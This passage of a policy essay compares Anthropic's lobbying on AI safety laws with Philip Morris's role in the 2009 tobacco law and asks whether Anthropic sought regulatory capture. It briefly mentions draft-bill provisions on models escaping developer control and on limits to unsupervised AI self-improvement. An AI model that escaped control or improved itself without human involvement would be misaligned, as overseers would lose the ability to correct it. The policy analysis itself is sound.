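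Critics complain that Anthropic's warnings are advertising and that they hurt the industry, and both complaints could be true. In the 1950s, Lorillard's health claims sold its Kent brand while reminding people that cigarettes were dangerous. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that Anthropic's warnings likewise impress engineers, safety researchers, corporate customers and investors, but make AI as a whole look unsafe to everyone else. She notes that airlines stopped advertising their safety because it made passengers think of crashes. One of Anthropic's television commercials, which Altman said he had taken for satire, showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI.

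If the parallel with Lorillard holds, Anthropic should find warnings less attractive as it grows, just as fear advertising never suited the largest cigarette makers. Baker was in effect asking Amodei to behave like the head of a large company. Amodei has already softened his message on jobs, and Ma reports that he now describes AI as multiplying what workers produce. He hasn't softened his message on catastrophe, and he published his warning about a swarm of AI agents only two months before Anthropic sold its shares. This is hard to explain as ordinary salesmanship, although investors who think dangerous AI must also be valuable might not have minded.

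Fear also hasn't reduced AI use the way it reduced cigarette sales in 1954. More than three-quarters of Americans trust AI only rarely or sometimes, according to a Quinnipiac poll that Gioino cites, yet their use of it keeps growing. Distrust may therefore lose AI companies more political support than customers, since politicians have more reason to restrain an industry when most voters would welcome a slowdown.

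## Whether the entrant captured the regulator or strengthened the rules

Legislators who want to restrain an industry need help from people who understand it, and a company known for safety is an obvious source. Philip Morris negotiated much of the 2009 American tobacco law with health groups, and Anthropic has worked on many of the major American AI bills since 2024. Critics say each company shaped the rules to suit itself.

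### How a company can gain from regulation

Many rules cost a small company more per sale than a large one. Suppose a law requires every cigarette maker to spend $5 million a year on testing. A company that sells 5 billion packs pays a tenth of a cent per pack, while one that sells 10 million packs pays 50 cents.

A large company can also gain when a law leaves existing products on sale but requires approval for new ones. Pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state or local laws on the same matter, helps too, because the company then has to influence only Congress, not fifty states that might each pass strict laws.

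Companies seldom win such rules alone. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described alliances of "Baptists and bootleggers," named after supporters of laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists backed the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers backed them because they sold more when the stores were shut. A safety-branded entrant can play both roles if it believes in a rule and also profits from it.

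Motive is therefore a poor test of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated firms at the public's expense. A better test compares the actual rule with the one a competent body with no stake in the industry would have chosen on the same evidence. Differences that help the company and hurt the public suggest capture. They don't prove it, because lawmakers may have compromised to win votes or other companies may have weakened the rule, so it also matters whether the company pushed for those differences or against them. A law that fails this test can still be better than no law.

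### Why Philip Morris wanted the 2009 law

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act gave the FDA authority over tobacco. *Compromise or Capitulation* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) describes it as a compromise between health groups and Philip Morris, the American cigarette business that stayed with Altria when PMI split off. Philip Morris's rivals Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the law, which opponents nicknamed the "Marlboro Monopoly Act."

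The nickname had some basis, because Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes and advertising limits make it harder for a small brand to catch up with a famous one. Glantz and colleagues argue that even a perfect law for public health would have helped Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo and the company led the market. But the law funded regulation through fees based on market share, so Philip Morris paid more than its smaller rivals.

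Philip Morris also hoped for protection from lawsuits. A 1998 company paper proposed that the government should make sure manufacturers added no extra risk to cigarettes and should keep smokers informed of the risks that remained. Glantz and colleagues read this as an attempt to shift responsibility for those risks away from the company. They also feared that companies would improve the image of their cigarettes by calling them "FDA regulated." The law barred companies from suggesting that the FDA endorsed their products, but Glantz and colleagues doubted that courts would let it block truthful statements that the products were regulated.

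### What critics said about pre-emption and procedure

Health groups had made trades before that hurt their cause. In 1965 Congress required warning labels but barred states and cities from restricting cigarette advertising, and the companies later used the labels as a defense in court. In 1970 health groups helped get cigarette advertisements off television and radio, but this also ended the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had to carry in reply. Sales had fallen sharply while those messages aired.

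The 2009 law returned some power over advertising to states and left them free to restrict sales. But it barred them from setting their own product standards, except on fire safety. States had already required cigarettes that were less likely to start fires, while the industry blocked action in Congress. Glantz and colleagues used this example to argue that pre-empting state standards would stop other useful experiments.

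They also thought the law's procedures invited years of lawsuits. Before setting a product standard, the FDA had to consider whether companies could technically meet it and whether it would create demand for contraband. The agency could require companies to reduce nicotine but not to eliminate it, and it couldn't ban cigarettes. The industry got three nonvoting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. In the 1960s and 1970s, the industry had used seats on a government working group to follow the government's plans and undermine research.

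Glantz and colleagues' best argument is that the health groups didn't reopen the deal when their position improved. The two sides had settled the basic terms years earlier, when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power. By 2009 the president was sympathetic, and an appeals court had just upheld the racketeering ruling against the companies. The health groups might have lost the law, though, if they had tried to renegotiate it.

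### What the law did to cigarettes

Although the industry had seats on the advisory committee, the committee concluded in 2011 that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health. Menthols made up more than a quarter of American cigarette sales, and Congress had exempted them when it banned fruit and candy flavors, which few cigarettes used. The FDA proposed a menthol ban in 2022, but the Biden administration delayed it and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025.

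An independent body would therefore have treated menthol differently. It is less clear that Philip Morris was responsible, because the leading menthol brand, Newport, belonged to Lorillard, which opposed the whole law. Congress had left states power over sales, which proved very valuable because it let them ban menthol cigarette sales when the FDA hadn't. Massachusetts did so in 2020 and California in 2022, and courts rejected the companies' argument that federal law pre-empted such bans.

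Marlboro had about 42% of the American cigarette market in 2009 and about the same share in 2024, as Glantz and colleagues would have predicted. But the market shrank by more than 40% over that period, and the adult smoking rate fell from about 21% to about 10%. The law seems to have protected Marlboro's market position more than smoking itself. Nobody knows how much faster smoking would have fallen under a stricter law.

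### What it did to newer products

Tobacco products on sale by February 15, 2007, didn't need the FDA's approval. This exempted Marlboro but almost no e-cigarettes, so the more dangerous product faced less strict requirements. The FDA extended its authority to e-cigarettes in 2016 and eventually set September 2020 as the deadline for applications. Companies had to show that selling a product was appropriate for protecting public health, taking into account both people who might start using it and smokers who might switch to it.

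The FDA estimated in 2016 that an application would cost about $130,000 on average for a liquid and $470,000 for a device. At that price, a small company with 100 liquids would have paid $13 million. Large companies spent much more on research, and Juul's application ran to more than 125,000 pages. Hundreds of companies applied for more than 6 million products, and the FDA rejected nearly all of them. By July 2025 it had authorized 39 e-cigarettes. The main newer products it has allowed come mostly from large companies:

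| Product | Type | First authorized | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Snus | 2015 | Swedish Match, now part of PMI |
| IQOS | Heated tobacco | 2019 | PMI |
| Vuse | E-cigarette | 2021 | R.J. Reynolds |
| NJOY | E-cigarette | 2022 | Independent then; Altria bought it in 2023 |
| ZYN | Nicotine pouch | January 2025 | PMI |
| Juul | E-cigarette | July 2025 | Juul |
| on! Plus | Nicotine pouch | December 2025 | Altria |

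An independent regulator might also have rejected many small makers' products, so their failures aren't all evidence of capture. Many sold sweet flavors without good evidence that these helped adults quit more than they attracted teenagers, and in April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the FDA in a case about such products. But an independent regulator is very unlikely to have designed a system in which a new cigarette could reach the market by closely resembling an old one, while an e-cigarette needed years of research. That part of the law helped every established cigarette maker, including those that had opposed the law.

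Many Chinese makers of disposable vapes ignored the system. Altria has estimated that illegal products make up more than 60% of the American e-cigarette market. Geek Bar, which the FDA hadn't authorized, was the brand most student vapers had used in 2025. Altria and the small companies that obeyed the law therefore lost sales to companies that didn't. By the start of 2026, the rules had given cigarette makers most of the legal market for newer products but had failed to control the illegal market.

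### Anthropic and the state bills

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. In 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and to rely more on penalties after serious harm than on enforcement beforehand. Legislators made many of the changes, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

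凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) translates into Chinese a December 7, 2026 post in which Amodei says he spent hours a day for weeks on the bill. He thought a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral. He drafted alternative versions and tried to soften the industry's opposition, but the other companies still found the amended bill too strict. He called the governor to repeat Anthropic's cautious support. He also says one investor made extreme threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

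The veto supports Amodei's reading of the politics, but it doesn't show that the amendments were worth making, since the weaker bill failed too. He believes safety advocates made things worse by pushing too strong a bill and helped unite a lasting coalition against regulation. That claim is hard to test, because companies and investors who expected to lose money from regulation had reason to organize anyway.

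After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group led by academics, which comes close to the independent body that the capture test requires. In June 2025 it recommended more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. SB 53, which Newsom signed that September with Anthropic's support, adopted most of this but didn't require outside audits. Amodei told a critic that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version and hadn't limited the bill, in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces. He says the bill's author had to compromise so that another large AI company would at least stay neutral. If so, Anthropic pushed the law toward what the experts wanted. Early drafts and letters to legislators could confirm this.

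New York's RAISE Act is weaker evidence that Anthropic strengthened the rules. In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that the bill didn't apply to those companies. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a milder version, closer to SB 53. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* listed RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws that Anthropic had helped to pass. Anthropic seems to have preferred the milder version of RAISE.

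Anthropic has since supported stricter rules. Amodei claims a key role in the Illinois law, which he considers the strongest in the country. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a conflict in Massachusetts over a proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Anthropic's support for the proposal doesn't look like an attempt to burden small companies, because the proposal covers large developers and Anthropic's biggest competitors oppose it.

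### Federal pre-emption and political money

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years without replacing state rules with federal ones. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he asked for a national transparency standard. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. A company that mainly wanted to escape strict state laws would have had good reason to support the ban.

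Another attempt soon followed. LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that any new ban would need real federal AI policy attached to win enough Democratic votes. This fits the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) finding that, with other technologies, Congress rarely pre-empts state law without a federal replacement. The Carnegie Endowment also finds that Congress is most likely to act when companies fear a growing number of state rules more than any single federal one. Anthropic was in roughly that position by the fall of 2026.

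In February 2026 Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI regulation. The group opposes Leading the Future, a political committee that had raised more than $100 million, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Such donations can also give a company influence over how politicians write the rules. A group linked to Public First supported Bores's campaign for Congress, but he publicly criticized Anthropic's federal proposal when it leaked, so the spending doesn't seem to have given Anthropic much influence over him.

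### The leaked draft

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

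Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that under the draft bill only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and that it would have to make its case to a federal court. Evaluators would register with the department. A lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The draft would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

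Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says both would override state laws on frontier AI, but only Anthropic's would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete for business by offering cheap, undemanding audits.

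Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out a bias in the draft's instructions to the court, which required it to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, users and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model alone. He thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. The draft also didn't let the Commerce Department set standards later as the technology changed. Hashim did find parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

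*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics. He promised to revise the section on pre-emption so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in ensuring labs could shut down their models. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and might need revisiting. He defended the need for a court, but said the bar shouldn't be so high that the government could never use its power.

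Amodei later said the draft was only one piece of what Anthropic wanted and that the company shouldn't have made it look like a complete bill. He hadn't read it himself, and he accepted responsibility for its mistakes. He maintained that Anthropic had always lobbied for what it proposed in public. That is hard to reconcile with the draft's treatment of evaluators:

| | June essay | October draft | November principles |
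|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A government agency, or private groups the government authorizes and inspects | Evaluators that register but need no license | Government agencies, or groups they license |
| Who can block a model | The government, with protection against arbitrary decisions | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, through a defined process |
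| What they can block | Deployment | Release or use | Release, and also training and use inside the company |

Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved. It was already fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and Mowshowitz says the government had also taken improvised action against Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Amodei also says that agencies with unlimited power to block products often become careless and lenient, while those that must justify their decisions to a court are more rigorous.

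The tobacco record gives him only partial support. The Supreme Court sided with the FDA over its rejections of flavored vapes, but in those cases the companies had to prove their products should be allowed. When the FDA had to justify new restrictions on cigarettes, lawsuits and delays often stopped it. In 2009 Congress required picture warnings on cigarette packs, and they still hadn't appeared fifteen years later. Anthropic's draft put the burden of proof on the government, as the law does for existing cigarettes, although Amodei's June essay had compared AI models to airplanes, which must meet safety standards before they can carry passengers.

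An independent body would probably want some protection against a president who blocked a model for political reasons. It would seem to have much less reason to tell a court to weigh only the harms of blocking, or to let evaluators certify themselves. Anthropic's draft fails the test on those points. This did little damage, because the draft never passed and Anthropic promised within days to change parts of it. But the promise came after a leak and public criticism, so it isn't evidence of what Anthropic would have accepted in private.

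OpenAI's federal proposal has a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposal specifies pre-emption in much more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on.

### What Amodei proposed in November

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the principles that Amodei published six weeks after the leak:

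1. Companies must assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed evaluators must test these models, and the government can block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators inside each company must have roughly the same access as employees.
4. Companies must not let AI improve itself without human involvement. One safeguard is a waiting period before a much more capable new model can help to build later ones.
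5. The law should also moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei also wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that federal law should mainly be a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from the advocacy group ARI, sets a similar standard. States would keep full authority until Congress had a strong system in place, and compliance would never give a company immunity. The October draft fell well short of that standard on state power, though Cimino says it preserved liability under state common law.

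### Too much regulation or too little

Critics have for years accused Anthropic of seeking protection from competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that he argued hurt start-ups. More than 100 start-ups had earlier signed a letter against SB 1047. Many would have been exempt from the bill, but they built products on models that larger companies gave away and feared the bill would make those companies stop.

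Some people who want more regulation also make this charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier*, believes that Amodei is sincere but that he supports only rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring everyone to adopt tests it already uses. Karpf expects evaluators with desks at Anthropic to eventually apply for jobs there because the company pays so well. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

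A company that sincerely believed in its safety tests would also want everyone to use them, so Karpf's observation is consistent with both sincerity and self-interest. His concern about evaluators is more useful. It suggests that the government should choose and pay them, and Anthropic's response to such a proposal would be evidence of its motives.

The exemptions for small developers are evidence against the idea that the rules protect large developers from new competitors. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for exempting companies that aren't at the frontier. SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a company just above the revenue threshold would spend about 1% of its revenue on it, and an exempt start-up would spend nothing. But Kaplan,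 Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, so some of the rules for individual models may not cover them either.

Limits on pace could give the leading lab stronger protection from competitors. Suppose its model scores 100 on a capability measure and a rival's scores 90. If the law lets each lab improve by 10 points a year, the leader can stay 10 points ahead. If the law bars everyone from going above 105, the rival can catch up. Both rules slow progress at the frontier, but the first protects whoever is ahead when it takes effect, much as the 2009 law may have protected Marlboro. Amodei's principle is compatible with either rule.

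Safety advocates mostly think the November principles are too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, and likes the idea of a waiting period. But in his group's model, the 60- to 90-day wait Amodei suggests would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. These estimates are very uncertain. Lifland thinks a safe slowdown would take many years and an agreement with China, and he would rather limit the computing power that labs use for AI research.

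Amodei says he read academic work on regulatory capture while preparing his SB 1047 proposals and concluded that it happens in some industries, but that critics misapply the idea to AI. He says the Trump administration is hostile to Anthropic partly because the company campaigned for regulation. That hostility is good evidence that Anthropic hasn't captured the administration, but not that the company's proposals serve the public, because an administration that opposes most AI regulation would object to self-serving rules as well as good ones.

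That could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, although Trump could veto what they pass. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. He has promised to support state and federal bills that fit his principles, or to propose amendments. The most revealing test would be a bill that Anthropic didn't write, which required licensed evaluators whom the labs don't choose and let states pass stricter laws. The amendments Anthropic proposed would show whether the company was trying to strengthen or weaken the rules.
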